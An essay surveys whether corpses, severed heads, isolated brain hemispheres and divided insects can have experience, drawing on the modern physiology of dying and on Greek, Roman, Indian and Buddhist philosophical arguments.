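# Whether a corpse, or a part of a body, can have experience after the organism has ceased to function

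## The question and the biology behind it

When an animal dies or is cut apart, matter that belonged to an experiencing creature remains. Philosophers have argued since the early Greeks over whether any feeling continues in that matter and, if so, who has it. Physiologists have tried to settle the question by experiment since the 1790s.

A man dies, and three days later his family buries him. His brain is still in his skull, but no blood has moved through it since he died, and microbes have already spread into his organs. *Complexity of human death* (Javan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that bacteria reach the liver less than three and a half hours after death, and the heart and other organs within 58 hours. Hardly anyone now believes that he can feel the earth on top of him.

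When a guillotine cuts off a prisoner's head, the brain is still whole and holds a little oxygen. For the first few seconds, its condition is probably close to that of the brain of someone about to faint.

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children with hemispherotomy, an operation that disconnects a damaged half of the brain from the rest of the nervous system but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. The child can recover and talk afterwards. The disconnected half stays alive, but it receives almost no sensory input and can't move the body. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) ask whether the disconnected half could support an island of awareness, a stream of experience that sensory input doesn't shape and movement can't express.

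The corpse and the head are remnants in the ordinary sense of being parts or remains of a former organism. The hemisphere is a remnant only in a loose sense, since the organism around it is still alive.

People who argue about such cases tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether any experience occurs in the remnant. The second is whose experience it would be. If a guillotined head sees the basket, for example, the one who sees it might be the prisoner who climbed the scaffold or someone who came into existence with the cut. The third is whether the part could already have had feelings of its own while the whole organism was alive.

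Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A physician could accept that the head is aware for three seconds and still deny that the prisoner is the one aware, because she thinks a person is a whole organism and a head is not. Someone else could hold that the disconnected hemisphere feels nothing now but had its own stream of experience until the operation ended it. And if the hemisphere was already feeling before the operation, the surgery isolated an existing subject rather than creating a second one.

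### Terms

*Experience*, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, means any state that there is something it is like to be in, from a toothache to a train of thought. The *subject* is whatever has the experience. This definition leaves open whether the subject is a person, an organism or a soul, because much of the dispute is about that question.

*Sentience* is the capacity for experience, though many writers use the word only for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A dog that enjoys the warmth of a stove is sentient, and it remains sentient in dreamless sleep, when it feels nothing.

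*Nociception* is the detection of harmful stimuli by nerves. When a hand touches a hot pan, nerve endings in the skin respond to the heat and send signals to the spinal cord. Pain is an experience distinct from these signals, which can travel without it. A *reflex* is a response of the nervous system that does not require decision or awareness, such as the kick of the leg when a doctor taps below the kneecap. The patient usually feels the tap, so a reflex does not show that someone is unaware.

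*Unity of consciousness* is the fact that the experiences a subject has together are parts of one overall experience. Someone who smells coffee while listening to the rain has a single experience that includes both. If one person smells the coffee and another hears the rain, nobody has both experiences. Cases of cutting challenge this idea because a cut can separate the tissue that supports one experience from the tissue that supports another.

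### What stops, and in what order

A death certificate gives a time of death, and families and courts need one. In *Between life and death*, a review of what happens in a brain deprived of oxygen, Charpier (2023) argues that recordings from dying brains have made the idea of death as a single event obsolete. He proposes a mixed model in which the decline is gradual but includes a few abrupt changes, and nobody can yet say at what minute it becomes irreversible.

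The brain starts to fail when blood stops reaching it, which may not be when the heart stops. Bird, Hornby and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the physiology of circulatory arrest in humans*, followed 39 adults as they died and found that the brain lost blood flow and oxygen before circulation stopped in the rest of the body. In a slow death, brain activity may therefore stop while the heart is still beating. Decapitation is the opposite extreme, since it cuts off the brain's blood supply at once.

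Consciousness seems to be lost first. Charpier knows of only one study that timed how quickly people lose awareness when blood stops circulating in the brain, and he calls it unethical. The experimenters compressed the arteries feeding the brains of schizophrenic patients and prison inmates. Within 5 to 7 seconds the subjects' eyes fixed and their field of vision narrowed. About a second later their heads dropped and they slumped in their chairs. The experimenters inferred loss of consciousness from loss of posture, which is weaker evidence than it looks, but the timing is consistent with what happens to people who breathe pure nitrogen. The electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, usually through the scalp) still showed slow waves at that stage, so awareness probably ends before electrical activity stops in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

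*Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* (Shemie and Gardiner, 2018) reports that consciousness and the cortical activity measured by EEG are both lost within 30 seconds of an abrupt stop in circulation. In rats, the EEG goes flat 30 to 60 seconds after the oxygen supply fails. Before that, it shows a short surge of fast rhythms, which some researchers connect with near-death experiences.

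Nerve cells can still be alive after a recording of the brain's electrical activity goes flat. They use energy to run pumps that keep sodium and potassium on the proper sides of their membranes. When the energy runs out, the pumps fail, the ions rush across, and a slow electrical wave appears on the flat trace. Physiologists named it the "wave of death". Charpier reports that it appears 50 to 120 seconds after oxygen loss in rodents. In patients with devastating brain injuries whose doctors had withdrawn life support, it appeared 13 to 266 seconds after electrical activity in the cortex stopped. The name makes the wave sound more final than it is. When experimenters restored oxygen to suffocated rats two to four minutes after the supply had failed, cortical cells recovered in roughly 60% of cases. *Spreading depolarization*, a review of the same phenomenon, describes it as the last reversible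 stage before nerve cells die from lack of blood.

The evidence is mixed on whether the brainstem outlasts the cortex. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and drives breathing and the reflexes of the eyes. In laboratory preparations, its cells withstand lack of oxygen better than cortical cells do. *Dilemmas concerning heart procurement in controlled donation after circulatory death* notes that the cortex can respond to stimulation for several minutes after circulation stops, and the brainstem perhaps for longer. But in suffocated rats, the pupils reached their fixed, maximal width at the same moment as the cortical wave, which suggests that at least one brainstem centre failed along with the cortex. The timing can't be given much more precisely than "minutes", and Charpier thinks only simultaneous recordings from many sites will settle the order.

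Spinal reflexes can continue after the brain has died, as long as blood still reaches the spinal cord. In patients whose brains have died while a ventilator keeps the circulation going, reflex movements tend to appear a few hours after the declaration of death, once the cord has recovered from the shock of losing its connection to the brain, according to *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain*. These cases don't show how long reflexes last after circulation stops, when the cord loses its blood supply too.

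Organs survive the organism for longer, and surgeons depend on it. Shemie and Gardiner point out that oxygenated blood can revive organs after death, inside the body or outside it. For the brain, the usual statement is that it cannot return to normal function after more than 8 to 10 minutes without blood at body temperature, but they add that the limit shifts with the conditions around the arrest. Kalfus, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, looked at a humbler question, how long one can still push fluid through the brain's vessels, and found a steady decline with no consistent sharp cut-off. (Ward works for Nectome, a brain-preservation company with an interest in a long window. And open vessels are a long way from a working brain.)

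Skeletal muscle stays excitable for hours after death. *Cell Mechanisms of Post-Mortem Excitability of Skeletal Muscle* (Stigter, Krap and Duijst, 2025) describes how the muscle responds when a forensic physician strikes the upper arm of a corpse. In the first 1.5 to 2.5 hours, the whole muscle contracts. At around four or five hours, the blow raises only a local bulge, and later only a weak one.

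Single cells survive longest. According to *Tracing the dynamics of gene transcripts after organismal death*, human white blood cells disappear type by type between about 60 and 86 hours after death, while muscle stem cells in mice lie dormant and can still regenerate muscle after 14 to 17 days. *Human muscle stem cells are refractory to aging* extends the finding to human muscle that reached the laboratory 2 to 11 days after death. Javan and colleagues also describe studies in which some gene transcripts in liver and prostate tissue rose in the days after death. These results call for some caution because, as *Postmortem Gene Expression and the Thanatotranscriptome* stresses, surviving RNA does not by itself show that a gene is still active.

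A dead organism can therefore contain living parts, and "corpse" has to mean the body left when the organism has died, even if some of its cells or organs still function. The boundary between a living organism and a corpse is not perfectly sharp. *When does life end?* reports that most biologists accept different concepts of an organism for different branches of biology, so two biologists could disagree about whether a ventilated body is a living organism without either being wrong about the facts. But life in the parts alone gives little reason to suspect that they feel anything. Few people think a muscle stem cell feels anything in a living person, and the person's death gives no reason to think it would start to. The remains that warrant concern are those with working nervous tissue, which stops working early in a body without circulation.

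### Evidence without report

We usually find out whether someone is in pain by asking, but a severed head has no lungs to speak with, and a disconnected hemisphere cannot send signals to any muscle. Movement is a poor substitute for an answer. One of the Dutch physicians saw a corpse's whole forearm bend when he struck the muscle, with no signal from any nerve. *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* describes a brain-dead patient whose left eye slowly opened whenever someone applied a painful stimulus to the left nipple, but not anywhere else. A relative at the bedside would have taken this for a response to pain. The most likely explanation is a reflex through the sympathetic nerves, which run outside the brain and can raise the eyelid.

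Lack of movement is also an unreliable sign that someone is unconscious. Bayne and colleagues describe patients with the most severe form of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, who lost all movement and even the reflexes of the head, so they looked brain-dead. Most of those who recovered were confused about that time, but some remembered being vividly conscious.

Investigators have had to rely on four kinds of indirect evidence. The oldest is behaviour. A twitch alone proves little, so the better studies test for responses that vary with the situation or seem suited to a purpose.

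Anatomical arguments compare what the remnant still has with what consciousness requires, so they are only as good as the underlying account of those requirements. For example, Bayne and colleagues distinguish two roles that structures beneath the cortex might play. These structures may simply switch the cortex on, in which case an electrode might replace them and an isolated hemisphere could in principle be conscious. Or their activity may be part of what consciousness physically consists in, in which case an isolated hemisphere could not be conscious, though a whole detached brain still might be.

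Electrical activity is more direct evidence of experience. Researchers can send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and calculate from the EEG how complex the brain's response is. Complexity is high in people who are dreaming or under the anaesthetic ketamine, who do not respond at the time but can describe their experiences afterwards. *Dilemmas concerning heart procurement* warns, however, that the absence of spontaneous electrical activity, though the accepted marker of absent consciousness, does not guarantee that consciousness is absent. Recordings from cortex isolated by hemispherotomy are also mixed. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* reports slow waves like those of sleep, but *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* finds continuing activity in a network that is prominent in people at rest.

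All of this depends on the fourth kind, analogy with people who can report. Researchers calibrate a measure on these people and then apply it to cases where no one can report. Bayne and colleagues compare the problem to that of the first thermometers, whose makers had to trust an instrument before there was a theory of heat to check it against, and they think careful extension from case to case can work here too. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the analogy with people weakens as the remnant becomes less like a person, and it applies much better to a severed head than to a headless frog.

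Even a perfect instrument could not identify whose experience it had detected. Suppose the disconnected hemisphere scored as high as a waking brain. Bayne and colleagues leave open whether the patient would then share a skull with a second subject, whose interests might differ from the patient's, or would be one subject with two streams of experience, only one of which the patient could report in speech.

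## Perceiving corpses, scattered souls and divided insects in Greek and Roman thought

Parmenides, who lived in the Greek city of Elea in southern Italy in the early fifth century BC, thought that a corpse perceives some things. His own words on this are lost, but Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil and successor, reported his view in *On the Senses*, a survey of earlier Greek views on perception. According to Theophrastus, Parmenides said that a dead man does not perceive light, warmth or sound, because the fire has left him, but does perceive cold, silence and the other opposites. Stratton, in *Theophrastus and the Greek Physiological Psychology Before Aristotle* (1917), compared Theophrastus' reports with the other surviving evidence and judged them highly accurate in general, so there is no special reason to doubt this one.

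Parmenides' claim that a corpse perceives cold follows from a theory that several Greeks shared. Theophrastus divides his predecessors into those who explain perception by likeness and those who explain it by contrast. He puts Parmenides in the first group, which held that a creature perceives a thing because it has something of the same kind in itself. Parmenides recognised two elements, one hot and one cold, and held that what a person thinks depends on how the two are mixed in the body at the time, with more heat making for better and purer understanding. On this theory, a living body can perceive both warmth and cold because it contains both elements. When the body loses its fire at death, the cold element remains and still perceives cold.

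Parmenides' claim that a corpse perceives cold and silence works only if these are things in their own right, rather than the absence of warmth and sound. A man who has gone deaf in his sleep hears nothing, but he does not perceive silence as someone does who walks into an empty church and notices how quiet it is. Theophrastus saw what the argument required, because he cites the corpse as evidence that Parmenides gave the cold element its own power of perception.

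The reasoning does not require the cold thing ever to have been alive, so it also implies that a stone perceives cold. Theophrastus adds that Parmenides accepted the general conclusion that everything that exists has some power of knowing. It is also unclear who or what perceives the cold. Stratton translates "a dead man", whereas Curd, in *Empedocles on Sensation, Perception, and Thought*, translates "a corpse". The theory does not settle the choice, because it contains no mention of a perceiver apart from the mixture.

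Whether this perception would be an experience depends on the meaning of the Greek verb *aisthanesthai*, which covers everything from a physical effect on a sense organ to full awareness. Curd distinguishes sensing from perceiving. A blind eye may still take in what objects give off, in which case it senses without perceiving. She uses the distinction to interpret Empedocles, a later thinker who also explained perception by likeness, but does not claim that he drew it himself. If it is applied to Parmenides, the corpse may merely respond to cold, as a puddle does when it freezes. Theophrastus gives some support to a bolder reading, since he says that Parmenides treated perceiving and thinking as the same. But Curd argues that Aristotle and Theophrastus wrongly attributed this view to Empedocles, and she takes Parmenides' surviving lines about the mixture to describe how people think when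 they rely naively on their senses, a condition he believed they could overcome. The surviving evidence does not settle which reading is right.

Theophrastus thought this approach failed, and his objections to Empedocles also apply to the corpse. Empedocles said that we perceive when particles from an object fit into passages in the sense organ. Theophrastus replies that lifeless things have passages too, so everything would perceive, and perceiving something would be no different from mixing with it. He also asks why, if the fire inside an animal matches the fire outside, the inner fire should perceive the outer rather than the other way round. Similarly, likeness alone can't explain why a cold corpse should feel the cold earth around it rather than the earth feel the corpse. Those who thought we perceive by contrast pointed out that we feel neither heat nor cold when we touch an object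 exactly as warm as our own flesh. If they were right, a corpse as cold as the ground around it would not feel the cold.

### Democritus and the leftover soul

Democritus of Abdera, who worked out the theory of atoms in the later fifth century BC, had a more specific reason to think that something mental might persist in a corpse. He took the soul to consist of small, round, fiery atoms spread through the body. These atoms constantly escape, and breathing replaces them. When breathing stops, the body loses soul atoms faster than it replaces them, but it does not lose them all at once. A body that everyone calls dead may therefore still contain some soul.

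Democritus's books are lost, so the evidence for his views on corpses comes from later writers, whose remarks Warren collects and weighs in *Democritus, the Epicureans, Death, and Dying* (2002). The Roman medical writer Celsus says that Democritus denied that any signs of death were sufficiently certain. The Christian author Tertullian says that Democritus noted the growth of nails and hair on bodies awaiting burial. Aëtius, a compiler of philosophers' opinions, reports that Democritus thought all things share in some kind of soul, even corpses, which keep a little heat after most of it has gone. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle, says explicitly that Democritus thought corpses perceive.

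Of these four, only Alexander clearly mentions sensation. Aëtius may do so, depending on how one adjective is read. Warren translates the phrase as "perceptible heat", but others take it to mean that corpses share in heat and sensation. Alexander makes his remark in passing, after an example of bad reasoning (corpses undergo change, things that perceive undergo change, so corpses perceive). Warren thinks that Alexander attributes the conclusion to Democritus, but not the fallacy.

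In Cicero's *Tusculan Disputations*, a speaker remarks that nobody believes a body feels pain after death. He adds that Epicurus accuses Democritus of believing it, but that Democritus's followers deny the charge. The accusation thus goes back to a rival atomist who had a strong interest in distinguishing his own position from that of Democritus. Alexander wrote more than four centuries after Epicurus and may have been repeating the charge rather than confirming it.

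Warren offers two replies that a defender of Democritus could have made. One is that warmth and growth are signs of some remaining function, but not of sensation. The other is that a body which still feels is dying, not yet dead, so Democritus never said that the dead feel anything. Each reply fits some of the evidence, and the second fits Celsus' remark particularly well. Democritus probably thought that dying was gradual and that some soul remained after the visible signs of life had gone. It is much less certain that he thought a corpse could feel, although his theory makes the idea natural. He held that perception happens when atoms from outside strike the perceiver's atoms, and a body with some soul atoms left would still contain something for them to strike.

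His observations were poor evidence in any case. Nails and hair seem to grow on a corpse only because the skin dries and shrinks back from them.

Warren suspects that Democritus studied corpses in order to show that the soul is mortal. If it fades out of the body bit by bit, it can't be an immaterial thing that leaves whole at the moment of death. This would also explain his interest in people who had apparently died and then revived, since a gradual death might stop halfway and reverse. Proclus, a much later Platonist, cites him on such revivals in defence of Plato's story of Er, a soldier who woke on his funeral pyre twelve days after falling in battle. But Democritus doesn't seem to have wanted anyone to worry about corpses. The Epicurean Philodemus approvingly quotes him as saying that people shrink from dead bodies only because of how they smell and look.

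### Epicurus' argument that neither the body nor the soul can feel

Epicurus, who opened his school in Athens near the end of the fourth century BC, needed a firmer line between the living and the dead. He tried to relieve the fear of death by arguing that death is nothing to us, because whatever has dissolved has no sensation. If a corpse kept even a little feeling, this argument would fail. His argument that the dead have no sensation appears in the *Letter to Herodotus*, a summary of his physics that Diogenes Laertius copied into his *Vitae philosophorum* (in Hicks's edition of 1925).

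1. The soul is a body. It acts on other things and they act on it, whereas the only incorporeal thing that exists by itself, empty space, can do nothing and undergo nothing.
2. The soul consists of very fine particles dispersed through the whole frame, and it has the largest share in producing sensation.
3. It can produce sensation only while the rest of the frame encloses it. Hicks explains in a note that the body keeps the soul atoms close enough together to vibrate in the way that sensation requires.
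4. The frame has no power of sensation in itself. It gets a share from the soul inside it, and loses that share when the soul leaves.
5. When the whole frame breaks up, the soul scatters and no longer has the same powers or motions.

For Epicurus, a corpse feels nothing because it has lost its soul, and the soul atoms feel nothing because they have lost the body that contained them. The argument elegantly rules out both a feeling corpse and a surviving ghost. Without the premise that soul atoms need a container to feel, Epicurus would have to admit that a cloud of them drifting out of a dying man might go on feeling for a while, perhaps as a very diffuse subject.

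Epicurus also says that a man who loses a leg loses the soul atoms in it but goes on feeling as long as enough of his soul survives in the rest of him. His body must still hold the atoms "which, however few in number, are required to constitute the nature of soul", but Epicurus doesn't say how many that is. Suppose that a man stops breathing at noon and that his soul atoms fall below the required number at two minutes past. Epicurus would have to say that the man can feel until then, and presumably also that he is still alive. In that case "the dead feel nothing" is true, but partly because Epicurus won't call anyone dead who still feels. Democritus could have agreed with that claim, and a pupil who feared feeling the undertaker's hands could not learn from it whether he would.

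Epicurus also needs the two minutes to be very short, and his school tried to show that they are. Philodemus argued that soul atoms are so small and mobile that they disperse almost at once, and that sensation ends as soon as any pain could begin. Warren finds Epicurean remarks about the process of dying rather implausible. He thinks the school preferred to talk about being dead, where its claims were easier to defend. This seems right, because the premises support the conclusion that a body without a soul feels nothing but can't establish how quickly a body loses its soul.

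### Lucretius on severed limbs and the man beside his own corpse

Severed parts are a harder case for Epicurus than whole corpses, since they often move. Two centuries later, the Roman poet Lucretius uses them to support the school's view in *De Rerum Natura* (Leonard's translation, 1916). He describes chariots with scythes on their wheels cutting off limbs so fast that the limbs quiver on the ground. One soldier fights on without noticing that he has lost his left arm and shield. Another tries to stand on a leg he no longer has, while the toes of the severed foot twitch nearby. A severed head keeps its eyes open and looks alive until it has given up the last remnants of soul. If you chop up a snake with an axe, every piece writhes, and the front part turns and bites at the rest to relieve the pain of the wound.

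Lucretius then argues that each piece of the snake must contain either a whole soul or part of one. If each contains a whole soul, the living snake must have had many souls, which he thinks absurd. So the snake had one soul, and the axe divided it. Since anything that can be divided can be destroyed, he concludes that the soul is mortal.

This is quite a good argument against an immortal soul, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks severed parts feel nothing. Warren observes that Lucretius avoids suggesting that dead or decaying bodies perceive, and even denies that soldiers wounded in battle feel pain, because the blow is so sudden and they are so caught up in the fight. But that denial is about the soldier, and leaves open whether his severed foot feels anything. Lucretius also says plainly that the front part of the snake bites because it hurts, so on his account at least one severed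 piece has an experience.

The severed head is also a problem for him. Earlier in the same book he places the mind in the chest and says that, without the mind, no part of the soul can stay in the body even for a moment. A head cut off from the chest should therefore lose its share of soul immediately, yet he says the soul lingers long enough for bystanders to see the eyes stay open. He could reply that the lingering is brief and that the remaining soul isn't enough for sensation. That would be consistent with Epicurus' threshold, but he would then have to explain why the front half of a snake is above it and a man's head is below.

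Lucretius also uses slow deaths as evidence. The toes and nails turn blue, then the feet and legs die, and cold creeps through the remaining limbs. He argues that since the soul fails in one region after another, it can't depart in one piece. Warren thinks this form of argument came from Democritus, though Democritus had talked about soul that remains after death, while Lucretius talks about feeling that disappears before it. Lucretius does let some soul atoms stay in the corpse, and uses them to explain where maggots come from. A rotting body may therefore contain many creatures that feel, even though the dead man no longer feels anything.

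Lucretius describes a man who says he believes that the dead have no sensation, but who is upset at the thought that his body will rot, burn or be eaten by wild beasts. According to Lucretius, the man doesn't quite believe what he says. When he pictures birds tearing at his corpse, he imagines himself standing beside it and attributes his own feelings to it. He forgets that in real death there will be no second self left to watch and grieve. Lucretius adds that if it is bad for a corpse to be in an animal's jaws, it should be just as bad for it to burn on a pyre, suffocate in honey, grow stiff on a slab of cold rock or be crushed under earth.

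This is a shrewd account of a common fear, but it shows that the fear is confused only if the corpse feels nothing, which Democritus had perhaps disputed. Lucretius also argues that even if the soul could feel after leaving the body, this would be nothing to us, because each of us is a union of soul and body. He adds that if time brought all our atoms back into their present arrangement, this would not concern us either, once our memory of ourselves had been interrupted. So he allows, at least for argument's sake, that what remains of a person could have experiences that are not that person's. This doesn't quite answer Democritus, because a body that still holds some of its soul has not completely lost the union. The man who dreads the pyre could say that he partly survives in what is left of that union.

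### Aristotle's dead eye and divided insects

Nearly three centuries before Lucretius posed his dilemma about the snake, Aristotle had worked out a way around it, based on a different idea of the soul. He held that a living thing's soul is its form, not a stuff that could leak out of the body or stay behind in it. This form is the organisation that gives a living thing the powers of its kind, which are feeding and growth in a plant, and also perception in an animal.

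In *On the Soul*, Aristotle says that if the eye were an animal, its soul would be sight, because sight is what makes an eye an eye. An eye that has lost its sight is an eye in name only, like the eye of a statue or a painted figure. He then argues that the whole power of sensation is to the whole body that can sense as sight is to the eye. According to this homonymy principle, a living hand and a dead one are homonymous, meaning that they share a name but not a definition, much as a river bank and a savings bank do in English.

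The principle rules out a dead eye that sees. To be an eye is to have the power of sight, and the thing in the corpse's socket has lost that power, so it is not an eye and the corpse has nothing there to see with. A leftover soul can't do the seeing either, because a power of sight can't exist without an organ, just as an axe's sharpness can't survive the melting of the axe. Aristotle's *De Anima* concludes more generally that the soul, or at any rate certain parts of it, is not separable from the body. It allows a possible exception for any part of the soul that is not the actuality of a body.

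Aristotle compares the soul to the power of sight rather than to the act of seeing. A sleeping dog therefore still has its soul, just as a closed eye is still an eye. In *De Anima (On the Soul)* he also says that a body "potentially capable of living" is one that still has its soul, not one that has lost it, so a corpse is not potentially alive.

The second step of the argument is a factual claim that the principle can't establish. The principle determines what to call an organ that has lost its power, but not when the organ loses it. Someone who thought that the eyes of a freshly severed head could still see might accept everything Aristotle says and conclude that they were still eyes. The principle therefore works well against Parmenides, who describes a completely cold corpse, but rather badly against Democritus, who describes one that is still dying. Thinkers in the medieval Islamic and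 Latin worlds later put the principle to further uses.

Divided insects test the principle much harder than a dead eye does. In the first book of *On the Soul* (411b), Aristotle reports that certain insects go on living when cut in two, and that for a while each segment both senses and moves. In the second book (413b), he reasons that each segment must also have pleasure and pain, because these accompany sensation, and desire, because it accompanies pleasure and pain.

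Aristotle says that each segment of a divided insect has a soul, the same in kind as the other's but numerically distinct, though one might have expected him to say that half an insect is an insect in name only. He explains that the soul was actually one before the cut but potentially many. He says this of plants, whose cuttings go on living apart, and adds that something similar happens with insects.

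For Aristotle, the living insect has one soul and is one perceiver, just as a line is one line although it could be cut at any point. Cutting the insect produces two perceivers, each with a soul that has all the original powers, including sensation and movement. If Lucretius' snake resembled these insects, Aristotle could reject both horns of the dilemma, denying that the snake had many souls while it was whole and that its writhing pieces contain fragments of a soul.

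The case also shows that the homonymy principle excludes less than it seems to. A dead eye is an eye in name only because it can't see, not because it is detached or its owner has died. A severed piece that can still sense has kept a power of soul. Aristotle says that the segments soon die because they lack the organs to keep themselves alive. For a short time, then, something that can't feed itself and is at best a failing organism still has sensation. Aristotle therefore offers no argument that a thing feels nothing once it is no longer a functioning organism.

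But Aristotle doesn't say in these passages what becomes of the original insect. It might be one of the halves, though there may be no reason to pick one over the other. It might have stopped existing when it was cut, in which case an animal can cease to exist without leaving a corpse. He also relies on the halves' behaviour as evidence that they sense. If movement is good enough evidence in half a wasp, it is not obvious why it shouldn't be good enough in the soldier's foot. Aristotle could say that a foot, unlike a segment of an insect, lacks the organs of sensation. That may well be true, but this argument from anatomy would need support from a theory of which organs sensation requires.

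The most serious gap in Aristotle's account is that it doesn't explain why an insect has only one soul before it is cut. Cutting adds nothing to the insect, so if the back half can sense one second after the cut, it is hard to see what it lacked one second before, when it had all the same parts and a better supply of food. Yet Aristotle says that there was only one soul then, and so presumably only one perceiver. He can maintain this if being part of a perceiving whole somehow prevents a thing from being a perceiver in its own right. The modern literature calls this an anti-nesting principle, and he neither states nor defends one here. Without it, "many in potentiality" records only that cutting the insect produces several perceivers. The halves that Aristotle knew of soon died, which made them easy to treat as a curiosity. Later philosophers could not dismiss the freshwater polyp for that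 reason, because its pieces grow back into complete animals.

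## Indian, Islamic and Latin medieval arguments about what makes a body feel

Aristotle did not explain why an insect contains only one perceiver before someone cuts it in two. The philosophers of Nyaya, an Indian school of logic and metaphysics, used a similar puzzle to argue that the body is never what feels. If a body were conscious, they said, its parts would be conscious too, and every human being would contain many conscious beings.

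For more than a thousand years, thinkers in India, the Islamic world and Latin Europe argued over whether feeling belongs to matter itself, to the way matter is arranged, or to something added to it. They repeatedly discussed corpses because a corpse has the same matter as the living body and, for at least a few hours, seems to have the same arrangement.

### The Nyaya argument that the body is not the subject

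The *Nyaya Sutra*, a collection of aphorisms from the early centuries AD, treats consciousness as a quality and discusses which substance has it. Vatsyayana, who wrote the oldest surviving commentary in about the fifth century, explains the argument that this substance is not the body.

1. A quality that belongs to the body, such as its colour, lasts as long as the body does.
2. A corpse is still a body, but it has no consciousness.
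3. So consciousness is not a quality of the body.

After arguing in a similar way that the sense organs are not conscious, Nyaya concluded that consciousness belongs to a self, an eternal substance distinct from the body. Vishvanatha's seventeenth-century textbook still states in half a line of verse that the body is not conscious, because the dead are a counterexample.

The *Nyaya Sutra* itself raises an objection to the first premise. A dark clay pot turns red in the kiln, so a thing can lose one of its own qualities and survive. It replies that the pot loses its dark colour by gaining another that excludes it, whereas a corpse gains no quality that excludes consciousness. This isn't very convincing, because a magnet can lose its magnetism without gaining an opposite quality, even though the magnetism was the magnet's own.

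The second premise needed no defence in India, because all sides agreed that corpses feel nothing. Parmenides would have rejected it.

Vatsyayana's other argument is that if consciousness were a quality of the body, one body would contain many subjects. People feel things in their feet as well as their hands, so the quality would be spread through the whole body, and each part would be conscious. But we know that two people are two subjects because their pleasures, pains and thoughts are separate, and we find no such separation inside one person. An opponent objects that hair and nails feel nothing, so consciousness isn't spread through the whole body. Vatsyayana answers that the body ends at the skin, so hair and nails aren't part of it.

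This argument works only for qualities that the parts share with the whole. If a statue is bronze all through, its arm is bronze, but the arm of a human-shaped statue isn't human-shaped. Consciousness might be more like shape. Also, if a man's foot had a pain that he did not share, he would not notice it and would go on reporting that he was a single subject. His report therefore shows that the experiences he has are unified, but not that nothing else in his body has experiences.

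The Nyaya argument from memory is stronger. A man who has lost a hand can remember what he touched with it. The Nyaya philosopher Udayana argued around the year 1000 that nobody remembers what someone else experienced, so if the hand had felt the touch, the memory should have been lost with it. This is a good reason to deny that the hand alone felt the touch, but a materialist can accept that and say that a larger part of the body, which the man still has, felt it.

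Even the self that Nyaya added is conscious only while it is connected to a living body and to an inner organ that directs attention. A liberated self, permanently free of bodies, has no experience, which rival schools mocked as the liberation of a stone. Nyaya therefore agrees with Epicurus that after death neither the body nor the soul can feel without the other. Unlike Epicurus's soul, however, the Nyaya self survives death and can be joined to another body.

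### The Carvaka reply from fermentation

The Carvakas, India's materialists, denied that there was any such self. Their books survive only in fragments, most of them in the works of opponents. In the fragments attributed to Brihaspati, the legendary founder, consciousness arises from the combination of four elements (earth, water, fire and air), as the power to intoxicate arises from ferment and the other ingredients of liquor. Grain and water make people drunk only after they have fermented together.

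This answers the first Nyaya argument. A corpse is a counterexample only to the claim that every body is conscious, which a Carvaka didn't need to make. It contains the ingredients of a living body, but no longer in the condition that produces consciousness, much as liquor that has turned to vinegar no longer intoxicates. Shantarakshita, an eighth-century Buddhist critic, attributes to the materialist Kambalashvatara the more specific view that consciousness arises from a body governed by its breaths. A corpse doesn't breathe, so it lacks part of the cause of consciousness.

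Opponents attacked the analogy itself. The *Samkhya Sutra*, a late text of another school that believed in immaterial selves, argues that each ingredient of liquor already has a slight power to intoxicate, which mixing merely concentrates, whereas earth and water have no trace of consciousness. Chemistry supports the Carvakas on this point, because yeast makes alcohol from sugar, which is not itself intoxicating.

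But the liquor analogy has two faults that better chemistry wouldn't fix. First, liquor intoxicates a drinker who is already conscious, so the example shows how a mixture can acquire a new power but not how it can acquire a point of view. Second, every drop of liquor contains alcohol. If consciousness were spread through the body in the same way, every part would have some, and the Nyaya objection that one body would contain many subjects would apply again. To avoid this, the Carvakas needed consciousness to depend on how the body's parts are organised, as a clock's ability to tell the time depends on how its gears are arranged. The surviving fragments mention combination and breath, but these go only part of the way towards such an account.

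The *Payasi Sutta*, an early Buddhist discourse, describes the experiments of Payasi, a materialist chieftain who doubts that there is another life. He seals a condemned man in a jar, heats it until the man is dead, opens it carefully and sees no soul come out. He has another man weighed, strangled and weighed again, and claims that the corpse is heavier. He also observes that the dead man has the same eye as before, with the same sights in front of it, yet doesn't see them.

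The monk Kassapa replies with a story about a conch shell. Villagers who have just heard one for the first time lay it down, strike it and shake it, but it makes no sound until someone blows into it. In the same way, he says, a body sees and hears only when it has vitality, heat and consciousness. The weighing story plainly gets the physics wrong, but the conch is a better model of a corpse than the liquor was. The silent shell has all its matter and shape but lacks a current of air, which is something added to the shell but hardly a player hidden inside it.

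### A meditator who resembles a corpse

The same three conditions recur in *The Greater Set of Questions & Answers*, an early Buddhist discourse in which the monk Sariputta explains what a body must lose before it lies "discarded & forsaken like a senseless log". He says the five senses depend on vitality, the force that determines how long someone lives. Vitality and heat depend on each other, like the flame and glow of an oil lamp.

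Sariputta then has to distinguish a corpse from a monk who has reached the cessation of perception and feeling, an advanced state of meditation. Sharf (2014) compares this state to a vegetative coma in *Is Nirvana the Same as Insentience?*. On most Buddhist accounts, the stream of mental events stops altogether for a time in this state.

Sariputta says that three kinds of activity have ceased in both a dead man and a monk who has entered the cessation of perception and feeling. Buddhist texts call these bodily, verbal and mental fabrications. Breathing is the bodily kind, the thinking that precedes speech is the verbal kind, and perception and feeling are the mental kind. According to *With Kāmabhū (On the Cessation of Perception & Feeling)*, a second discourse on the subject, the verbal kind stops first, then the bodily, then the mental. A monk in cessation is therefore not breathing, thinking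 or feeling anything. But he still has his vitality and heat, and his faculties are exceptionally clear, whereas the dead man's vitality is exhausted, his heat has gone and his faculties are scattered.

Sariputta also argues that vitality can't be the same thing as feeling. If it were, a monk whose feeling had stopped would have no vitality left and could never come out of cessation, but monks do come out. The argument depends on reports that Buddhists accepted and others need not, though dreamless sleep would be nearly as good an example. The conclusion implies that signs of life in a body, or in any remnant of one, don't by themselves show that it has experience.

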